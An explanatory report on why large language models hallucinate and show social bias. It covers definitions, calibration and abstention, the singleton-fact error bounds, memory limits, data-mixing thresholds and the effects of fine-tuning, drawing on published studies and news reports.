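# Why hallucination and bias persist in large models trained on mixed data, and how far they can be reduced

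## What do "hallucination" and "bias" mean, and what would it be to eliminate them?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and write the summaries search engines now place above their links. Through successive generations, these models have continued to state falsehoods as fluently as truths, which researchers call hallucination, and to describe or treat groups of people unequally, which is social bias.

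One example of a hallucination is the nonexistent precedent that a senior crown prosecutor cited in the High Court of England and Wales in 2026. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to its report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

The biased output comes from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. In August 2026, Tangermann and Christian typed in that they were alone with an African (*Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice"*, 2026). The summary advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. Naming an Indian brought similar advice. The French media then covered the story widely. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026)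 reported starkly different advice depending on the nationality in the question. Imperatrice (*« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, 2026) repeated the experiment with several models and several origins, and Saliou (*Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, 2026) reported racist biases in ChatGPT and Claude as well as Gemini. These are journalists' spot checks. The problem they report is that the advice changed when only the nationality changed. Cautious advice can be reasonable in itself, since a person who types such a sentence may well be frightened.

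### How developers make a language model

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The Eiffel Tower stands in", it might give "Paris" 0.97, "Rome" 0.002, and the rest to thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …, where each factor is the probability of one token given all the text before it. Everything the model retains from training is in its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that turn the input into these probabilities.

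Pretraining sets those numbers. Developers run the model over a very large body of text, compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjust the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. The usual penalty is −log P(actual next token). With natural logarithms, it is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01.

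Post-training turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The model first learns to imitate example responses. It then trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally it attempts problems and receives a reward for good solutions, many of which a program can check. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter version took about nine days, compared with 47 for the earlier stages.

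Olmo 3's developers published all of its training data, unlike the makers of the leading commercial models, though Olmo 3 is neither large nor new by the standards of late 2026. Its pretraining text is a mixture of sources, and each source's share of the text is called its mixing ratio.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
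| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

*Pretraining mixture of Olmo 3, from Ettinger and colleagues.*

The developers repeated some sources, so these take up more of the mix than their size would suggest. Code, for example, appears about three times on average. Filtering out spam, duplicates and non-English text cut the web text from 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Software then sorted these by topic and estimated quality so that the developers could include the best pages several times and leave out the worst. To choose the ratios, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a formula to the test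 scores and took the mixture with the best predicted result.

A different team using different tests would have chosen a different mixture. Ai2's *Olmix* (2026), which presents a method for making this choice, says there is "no universal formula". Not all of the text was written by people, either. After the main pretraining, Olmo 3's developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, more than half of which they label synthetic. Most of the synthetic text consists of exercises, questions and worked solutions that other models wrote or rewrote.

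### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the material supplied to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the doctoral dissertation title and the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote a research paper on why such errors arise. The chatbot gave three different titles and three dates, all of them wrong.

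The output in that case is judged against the world, whereas a summary of a document the user supplies is judged against the document. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that contradicts its source by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. If a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, the article neither contradicts nor supports the claim.

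Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy can conflict. If the supplied article says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a faithful summary will repeat the mistake, while one that silently changes "Rome" to "Paris" will be accurate but unfaithful to the article. Which summary counts as an error depends on what the user wanted.

Papers define hallucination differently, so two published "hallucination rates" may not measure the same thing. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, calls a contradiction of the source "intrinsic" and an unverifiable addition "extrinsic". It also reports a second pair of terms, "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the input. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the second pair confuses the cause of an error with the standard for judging it. But it uses "extrinsic" differently from the survey, for a failure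 to recall what the training data contained. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates hallucination from factuality because factuality requires an outside authority, whereas anyone can compare a response with the evidence it was supposed to use. This makes hallucination easier to measure, but a definition that looked only at supplied evidence would not easily cover errors like the one about Kalai's birthday, where the user supplied none, and such errors are much of what people worry about.

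Unlike a lie, a hallucination does not require the speaker to believe the statement is false or to mean to deceive. The definition therefore doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs, which is contested. The three different dissertation titles given in answer to one question look more like guesses than lies, since a liar who is hiding the right answer can repeat the same false title.

Ordinary reasoning errors are harder to distinguish from hallucinations. A model that gives 17 × 24 as 398 has also made a plausible, false and confident statement (the product is 408). But the question contains everything needed to answer it, so working through the steps again can expose the mistake, whereas a stranger's birthday can't be found by reasoning. The boundary is not sharp, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) counts logical inconsistencies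 as hallucinations too. The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

### Social bias

Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats groups of people or viewpoints, judged against a stated standard. The difference must be systematic because a model's answers vary between runs, so a single odd reply is weak evidence of bias. Researchers therefore test a model on many pairs of inputs that differ only in signs of group membership.

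A model can treat people unequally in its decisions, such as whom it shortlists or what salary it suggests, or in how it portrays them, such as which adjectives it applies to whom. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?* that audits often report unequal portrayals, such as which occupations a model links to which groups, without establishing that these change any decision.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, measured both on the same candidates. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, some of them several years old, then estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short rationale. In the role of a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that were $899 higher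 on average for the male versions. Its rationales used more words of warmth and fewer words of agency, such as "decisive", for the female versions. Across the models, the recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management for men.

The male and female versions also used different descriptive phrases, such as "technical lead" versus "people manager", and the differences in the rationales largely echo those phrases. The portrayal result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the models respond to gender itself. In a separate test, the researchers gave both versions the same phrases, and a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in some models but not all.

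Under the definition's last clause, whether a result counts as bias depends on the stated standard. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measures the callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applicants a model would invite, and its standard is equal treatment whichever group gains. By that standard, the gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants in one older model is bias, and so is the gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants in a newer one. Someone who thought a screening tool should offset discrimination elsewhere would judge the second gap differently, even if they accepted the same numbers.

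### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model gives 100 answers, each with a stated probability of 80%, it is calibrated at that level if 80 are right and overconfident if only 60 are. A model can be calibrated even when it lacks the information to answer correctly. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday can give each day a probability of 1/365 and be perfectly calibrated, but any date it names will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

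In such a case the model would do better to abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know". Suppose a calibrated model is asked 200 questions, and its best answer has a 90% probability of being right on half of them and 30% on the other half. If it answers every question, it will on average get 120 right and 80 wrong. If it answers only when the probability exceeds 50%, it will on average get 90 right and 10 wrong, and abstain on 100. Abstaining therefore prevents 70 errors but loses 30 correct answers. The other 10 errors remain because even a calibrated model gets one in ten answers wrong when it assigns them a probability of 90%.

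OpenAI's figures for two of its 2025 models show a trade of this kind on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%. The error rate, or wrong answers as a share of all questions, fell from 75% to 26%. Some benchmarks instead report the non-answer error rate, or wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly, which fell from about 99% to 33%. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, which neither measure shows.

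### What "eliminate" could mean

In the most demanding sense, eliminating hallucination means that a model makes no error on any possible input. In Cossio's formal version, f(s) is the one correct output for each finite string of text s, and h[i] is the model after the i-th stage of its training. The model hallucinates if at every stage i there is at least one s for which h[i](s) ≠ f(s). Hallucination is eliminated if there is a stage at which h[i](s) = f(s) for every s. There are infinitely many strings, and a model that gets even one wrong fails the standard, even if nobody will ever type that string. Because f(s) is the only correct output, "I don't know" also counts as an error wherever f(s) is something else.

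An engineer would more likely mean that errors are too rare to matter on the inputs people actually send. This requires choosing which inputs to count and how rare is rare enough. At one false answer in 100,000, a service that handles a billion questions a day would give 10,000 false answers a day. Most users would never notice one, but a hospital using the service for drug doses might want a stricter limit. The choice of inputs matters too, because a model could meet the limit on trivia and miss it badly on legal precedents.

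Elimination might also mean that the model gives no wrong answers because it abstains whenever it is unsure. A program that always replied "I don't know" would meet this standard, so the standard is only interesting if the model must also give some minimum of right answers. A calibrated model can still fail it, as the ten remaining errors in the example of 200 questions show.

Much of the public disagreement comes from mixing these senses. Cossio describes hallucination as theoretically inevitable and OpenAI denies that it is inevitable, but both could be right. Cossio's claim covers every possible input and counts abstention as failure, while OpenAI's relies on models being able to abstain.

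Social bias is also harder to define, because "no bias" is meaningless until someone specifies which outputs to compare, between which groups and by what standard. A developer could eliminate the salary gap in a test like that of Keita and colleagues and leave the adjectives unchanged. Adding measures to cover every kind of unfairness does not solve this, because several theorems show that some reasonable standards of fairness cannot in general be met at the same time. A claim to have eliminated bias therefore applies to a particular measure, which a reader needs to know before judging the claim.

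## Why does a model trained only on true text still state falsehoods?

A model trained on web pages picks up some of their errors, so cleaning the training text would reduce hallucination, but only in part. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model trained on error-free text can still have to state falsehoods if it predicts text well and some facts follow no pattern.

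Their example is an online post in which a named person reports eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many such posts, so a good predictor has to give some probability to new ones. These probabilities are useful on a phone keyboard, which might offer "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But a language model also uses them to generate text. When it writes such a post by itself, it combines a person, a restaurant and a day. Nearly all such combinations are false, and the training text doesn't show which new ones are true.

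Kalai and Vempala showed that a model trained only on true text hallucinates at a rate close to, or higher than, the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Their setting did not include questions or "I don't know" answers, but they later added both with two OpenAI researchers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) derives the result from a theorem that covers errors of any kind.

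### Generating statements and judging them

The theorem relates generating statements to a task that looks easier, judging whether a given statement is valid. The plausible statements form a finite set, made up of the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. The task is to judge whether each item in a quiz is valid. Half of the items are drawn from V in proportion to how often they occur in the source of the training text, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from E.

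Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives each statement a probability of being generated. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, count the model's answer as "valid". Otherwise count it as "error". The theorem is then:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates a statement above the threshold and how often the source does.

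Suppose the source consists of 1,000 true statements, each giving one person's birthday and each equally common. There are 365 possible dates per person, so |E| is 364,000. The training data includes 800 of the birthdays, and the model generates each of these with probability 1/1,000. The model has learned the other 200 names but not their dates, so it spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over the 73,000 possible pairs of those names and dates. Each pair gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold.

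In the quiz, this model accepts the 800 birthdays it has seen, rejects every error and wrongly rejects the 200 true birthdays it has not seen. It misclassifies a fifth of the valid items, which make up half the quiz, so it gets 10% of all items wrong. It is perfectly calibrated because it and the source both produce one of those 800 birthdays 80% of the time. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

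The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only misjudged items are errors that the model accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|. So these errors contribute at least twice as much to the error rate as to the quiz result.

Below the threshold, the only misjudged items are valid statements classified as errors. Let B be the probability that the source produces one of these. They make up B/2 of the quiz, because valid statements fill only half of it. By the definition of δ, the model generates statements below the threshold with probability at least B − δ. Valid statements account for very little of this, since there are at most |V| of them and the model generates each with probability at most 1/|E|. The model therefore generates errors below the threshold with probability at least B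 − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

Anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise will also make a calibrated model generate errors. The proof does not depend on the model being a neural network or generating one word at a time.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

The theorem matters only because pretraining discourages a large δ. In the example, a model that generated only the 800 known birthdays would never be wrong, and its δ would be 0.2, which cancels the bound. But it would give the other 200 true statements a probability of zero. The pretraining penalty is −log of the probability given to the actual text, so it would be infinite if one of those statements appeared in the training text.

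Less extreme miscalibration also raises the penalty. Suppose the source produces statements from the above-threshold group with probability a, and the model does so with probability b. Multiply the model's probability for each statement in the group by a number s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The average penalty becomes

constant − a ln s + ln(sb + 1 − b)

and its slope at s = 1 is b − a, whose size is δ. If b is 0.9 and a is 0.8, the slope is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller lowers the penalty. Training that is able to make this adjustment will keep making it until b is close to a.

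The argument concerns the average penalty over all the text the source could produce. A model could do very well on the training documents by reciting them, and if they were all true it would make no errors, as OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 preprint of the work. But such a model would predict new text badly, and predicting new text is the purpose of pretraining.

Some evidence suggests that pretrained models are calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test closely matched how often its answers were correct after pretraining, but matched less well after post-training. Kalai and Vempala reprint these results but point out that their theorem concerns calibration on freely generated facts, which is different from choosing among four options. Calibration on generated facts would be hard to measure directly because one fact can be worded in many ways.

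### Facts that appear only once

For birthdays and similar facts, the quiz result depends on how many of them the model never saw. Nobody can count the facts missing from a corpus, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 uses the facts that appear exactly once to estimate how much is missing.

Suppose six of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday and the other four each give a different stranger's. Those four are singletons, meaning their facts appear only once. If one example is removed at random, the chance that its fact is missing from the rest is 4 in 10, because only a singleton's fact would be missing. The removed example is a random draw from the source like any other, so the singleton share also estimates the chance that the next draw will give a new fact. This share is calculated from all training examples (4 of 10, or 40%), not from distinct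 facts (4 of 5, or 80%).

Training gave no information about an unseen birthday, so we can treat the true date as drawn at random after training. Suppose the model's threshold accepts k of the 365 dates. The model rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts, on average, a share k/365 of the false dates. These two error rates add up to 1 for any k, and each has half the weight in the quiz, so the model's expected error rate on this person is one half. The factor of 2 in the theorem cancels this half, leaving the whole unseen share.

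The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* works out the remaining terms. With a probability of at least 99%, any way of training a model on N examples gives

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton share. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 is the number of wrong dates. The third term allows for luck in the sampling. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton share of 20%, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured, the bound depends heavily on N.

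| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

*Birthdays with a singleton share of 20% and δ = 0, calculated from the formula of Kalai and colleagues.*

The proof is too loose to give a bound at 100,000 examples, but that is no evidence that a model trained on that many would be accurate. By another result in the supplement, the unseen share would still be within about 3.5 percentage points of 20%, with the same 99% probability.

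The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. It recalls every answer it has seen, and on the other questions it abstains exactly as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the minimum error rate for calibrated models is between 18.0% and 20.1%.

This model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often writers abstain on a question, and writers abstain when they don't know the answer. An obituary writer knows the subject's date of birth and states it confidently. The model can copy that confident tone without having learned the date for a particular person.

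The singleton share varies greatly between kinds of fact. It is practically zero for capital cities, which appear very often and which models rarely get wrong. It is high for the details in obituaries and the minutes of town meetings, most of which nobody repeats. Collecting more text may not change this much, because many natural quantities follow a power law, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Kalai and Vempala note that in such data the share of items that appear once often stays about the same as the collection grows.

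### Errors that a better model would avoid

The singleton bound does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, the invented book or article. Authors want people to notice their work, so a title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV, in several indexes and in other papers' references. Few titles should therefore appear only once in the training text, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the problem is in the model. A neural network does not store titles as reliably as a database filled from the same text would.

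The classification theorem covers such cases too, because a classifier can also fail when it is the wrong type to capture a pattern that does exist. One example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. When it completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of", so "her mind" has the same probability in both sentences, and so does "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, at least half the model's answers are wrong, however much text it was trained on.

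More recent models had similar trouble counting letters. OpenAI reports that in ten trials DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Other models from early 2025 did no better, and some answers were as high as 6 and 7. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

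Better models make far fewer errors such as miscounting letters. This is not evidence that errors about singleton facts, which appear only once in the training data, have fallen as much, because a model cannot use reasoning to work out a birthday it has not learned.

### Testing the singleton relation

The relation is hard to test on a commercial model because outsiders cannot count how often each fact appears in the training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) instead built their own data from film records in the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each record was repeated. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 records and had each model generate another 10,000. They counted a generated record as a hallucination if it matched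 no true record.

As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. This is half as steep as the lower bound for a perfectly calibrated model. The results are still consistent with the bound, because it subtracts miscalibration, and these models became less calibrated as the singleton share rose.

If miscalibration lowers the bound, deliberately making a model less calibrated might reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this by further training language models from 2019 and 2020 on 10,000 invented biographies. In the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times. With a singleton share of about 28%, this reduced hallucination by roughly 40% in the small version of T5, a Google model. The model became overconfident about the repeated biographies and so generated fewer uncertain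 ones. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed flat, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

The 40% figure may not apply to chatbots. In two versions of GPT-2, whose basic design is closer to that of chatbots, repeating examples at the end made hallucination worse, while repeating them at the beginning reduced it by 8 to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained with repeated examples may keep bringing up the repeated facts. The relation between singletons and hallucination looks better supported than the remedy, though only for small models and very regular facts. The paper lists Kalai and Vempala, whose theory it tests, as its reviewers.

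### Giving up calibration

All of these bounds contain the term δ, so they apply to a model only while its δ is small. Pretraining makes δ small, but post-training has other objectives and can make it large. Suppose post-training teaches the model with 800 known birthdays to reply "I don't know" about the other 200 people. The model now makes no errors, but its δ is 0.2 because it abstains where the source would have given a date, and the lower bound disappears.

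"Miscalibrated" has a slightly unusual meaning here, which is that the model no longer gives dates at the same rate as its training source. If asked how sure it was of each answer, the model could still give perfectly accurate probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that states its confidence accurately and rarely hallucinates.

OpenAI gives an even simpler counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers could answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI argues that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that have had no post-training. Its experiment with putting scoring rules in the question addresses the separate issue of why post-training has not reduced hallucination further.

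Miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a simpler property than calibration makes hallucination unavoidable. They call it "innovation", the probability that the model generates a statement absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model with any innovation will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and more training data alone will not prevent it. This is because unseen statements are all equally likely to be true and very few of them are, as with the possible dates of a stranger's birthday.

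That assumption fits birthdays but not knowledge in general. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly state a sum that nobody has written down. The results therefore apply to arbitrary facts, for which a model must either repeat what it has read or abstain to avoid stating falsehoods.

The theory's numbers also depend on assuming that training examples are independent random draws from one unchanging source, and that each contains one fact with only one possible wording. Kalai and colleagues expect that relaxing these conditions, or allowing false statements into the training text, would only raise the error rate. That is plausible, but the singleton share of a real corpus is still a poor guide to what is missing from it. Developers delete duplicate pages and repeat the sources they like best, as Olmo 3's did, which changes the number of singletons without changing what people know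 or ask. The theorem's error rate also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so someone who asks only about famous people will see far fewer errors, and a genealogist will probably see more.

### When memory is limited

A model that repeats what it has read and abstains on everything else must be able to tell the two apart. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that this becomes a problem when memory is limited. Their task is otherwise as easy as possible. The training data are perfect, and the world is "closed", meaning that every statement outside the list of known facts counts as false. The model only has to recognise the facts on the list.

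Computer scientists have long used the Bloom filter as a compact way to check whether an item is on a list. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store an item, a program uses a fixed rule to compute several positions from it and sets the bits there to 1. To check an item later, the program computes its positions again and accepts the item if all of those bits are 1. An item on the list always passes, but one that isn't will occasionally pass too, when other items happen to have set all of its bits.

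Tolerating some false positives saves a lot of memory. Storing a list of 10,000 thirteen-digit numbers exactly, out of 10 trillion possible numbers, takes about 31 bits per listed number. If a program may wrongly accept 1% of the numbers that are not on the list, the theoretical minimum falls to log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits per listed number. A program with the same memory that stored some of the numbers exactly and forgot the others would keep only about a fifth of the list.

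Guo and Li prove that a similar trade applies to a model that gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. They measure its errors with a logarithmic penalty like the one in pretraining, and they assume that facts are a tiny share of all plausible statements. One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to give doubtful statements a middling confidence. The best use of the memory turns out to be neither of these. If the average penalty allowed on facts is ε, the optimal model gives every fact the same confidence, e^(−ε), which is about 0.90 for ε = 0.1. It gives most non-facts a confidence of exactly 0. But it gives the remaining non-facts the same 0.90 as the facts, and their share is

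share of non-facts accepted as facts = 2^(−b)

where b is the number of bits of memory per fact. With 3 bits the share is 12.5%, and with 10 bits it is about 0.1%.

No confidence threshold can then remove the hallucinations, because any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts these non-facts. A model with a given amount of memory could accept fewer falsehoods by rejecting some facts, but this trades one kind of error for the other. As the number of plausible statements grows without limit, accepting no falsehoods would require either unlimited memory or rejecting every statement.

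To test the prediction, Guo and Li trained very small models, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all other possible strings. As predicted, the models gave some non-facts the same high confidence as the facts. They used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. The match was not perfect, since the confidences spread out instead of gathering at one point when training gave little weight to facts. When facts made up 30% of all statements, the excess over the minimum rose to 40–45%, so the theory fits best where facts are rare.

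They also adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, by training a small set of added parameters on 10,000 facts. The facts were random numbers in some runs and real ISBNs (book identification numbers) in others, where the false ISBNs mixed in had realistic prefixes and correct check digits. Over twelve runs, the model came within 14 to 22% of the theoretical minimum. Pretraining made this training faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off. In one ISBN run, the model stored about 3.4 bits per ISBN, and even an optimal model with that much memory would accept about 9% of the false ones.

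The models in these experiments were trained to accept or reject strings, so it is unclear how often a chatbot writing an answer would produce one of the falsely accepted statements. It is also unclear how short of memory large models are. They have billions of parameters, but Guo and Li argue that only a small part of this capacity is available for arbitrary facts, because learning grammar and other regularities reduces the training penalty more and so takes precedence.

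An experiment by Pan and colleagues supports the view that limited memory causes some of these errors. A model of about 253 million parameters, trained on 400,000 invented profiles, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in the data. A much smaller model was wrong about nearly all of them, though its answers were grammatical and specific. The singleton bound, which concerns facts that appear only once in training, doesn't explain these errors, but limited memory does. This limit applies only to facts a model must store in its parameters, not to facts it can look up in an outside source.

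## What happens when the training sources differ in quality and contradict each other?

A model can have enough capacity to store a set of facts and still not learn them if they make up too little of its training text. A real corpus mixes a little reference material with a lot of ordinary web text, and the model stores what it learns from both in the same limited set of parameters. The sources also contradict one another, and some facts appear so often that the model learns them instead of others.

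### Competition for memory

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained only on invented biographies stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so doubling the model's size doubles what it can learn. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that this relation does not hold when the biographies are mixed with web text.

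Each invented person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The wording and order of the sentences changed each time a biography appeared. To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it continued with exactly the right city.

When the training text included 320,000 biographies, the smallest models learned almost none of them. Above a certain model size, accuracy quickly climbed past 60%, and this threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the text. The share of biographies in the text also had a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies were 25% of its text or less, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy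 when they were 30% of its text but reached 80% accuracy when they were 40%.

Longer training hardly helped. At a ratio of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but both still recalled almost none of the biographies.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most for the space they need. Pretraining lowers the average penalty for wrong predictions, so the best use of each bit of memory is whatever lowers that penalty most. When the facts are a small share of the text, the two options compare roughly as follows:

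saving from one bit spent on a fact = f

saving from one bit spent on web text = αA / M^(α+1)

Here f is the share of predictions that depend on the fact, and M is the memory the web text already occupies. The constants A and α describe how the penalty on web text falls as models grow. The second saving shrinks as M increases, because a good learner picks up the most useful patterns first.

Suppose each biographical fact affects one prediction in a billion, and using the next bit of memory for web text would reduce the average loss three times as much as using it for a biography. An ideal learner uses its memory for web text until the reduction from another bit falls to one billionth of a bit. It then uses all further memory for the biographies until it has learned every one. The change is abrupt because the biographies are equally common and so become worth learning at the same point. Longer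 training doesn't change the outcome, because it adds web text along with repetitions of the biographies, so f stays the same.

The formula implies that the minimum frequency a fact needs for a model to learn it falls as a power of the model's size. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15, close to the 1.28 they had predicted. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They found a similar pattern in three families of publicly released models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common a fact is.

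Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, though the threshold in the mixing ratio also appeared in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A real corpus would probably not show such a sudden jump, because its facts differ in frequency and each has its own threshold. A source's mixing ratio also doesn't show how common its facts are. Wikipedia is a tiny part of Olmo 3's mix, but many other pages repeat its facts.

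One remedy is to remove some of the biographies from the training data. With all 1.28 million included, the model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of them, even when they made up 30% of the training mix and its general performance had already dropped by about two percentage points. Keeping a random quarter of the biographies raised accuracy to 23.5%, and keeping 56% raised it to 39.8%. When 62.5% were kept, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

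The other remedy is to repeat the facts in fewer words. Gu and colleagues added records containing only a name, birth date and occupation for 275,000 real people with Wikipedia biographies. They kept the overall mixing ratio at 10%. When the short records amounted to 30% of the original biographies' length, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

Both remedies make the chosen facts more frequent without giving the model more memory, so they can change which facts a model of a given size gets wrong, but they can't make room for every fact. A model can't learn a biography that the developers have discarded, and short records help only with the facts that someone chose to put in them.

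The thresholds also make it harder to choose a data mixture by comparing tiny models, as Olmo 3's developers did. Gu and colleagues warn that a tiny model may gain nothing from a source that a large model would learn well, so the comparison can undervalue that source.

### Adding the missing facts later

A developer could instead try to teach the missing facts by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects what the model already knows. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, and factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

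The researchers first identified which facts the model didn't know. They asked it each question with ten different sets of examples, and each time took its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

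The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped at the point of best accuracy on separate questions, usually after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it made more mistakes on the test. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

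where accuracy is in per cent, and k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. Each newly learned unknown fact thus did about as much harm as a known one did good.

The training also damaged the model's recall of facts it had known very well. After 50 passes through a set consisting only of unknown facts, the model correctly answered 56% of the test questions for which its most probable answer had always been right before, compared with 98% after equally long training on well-known facts.

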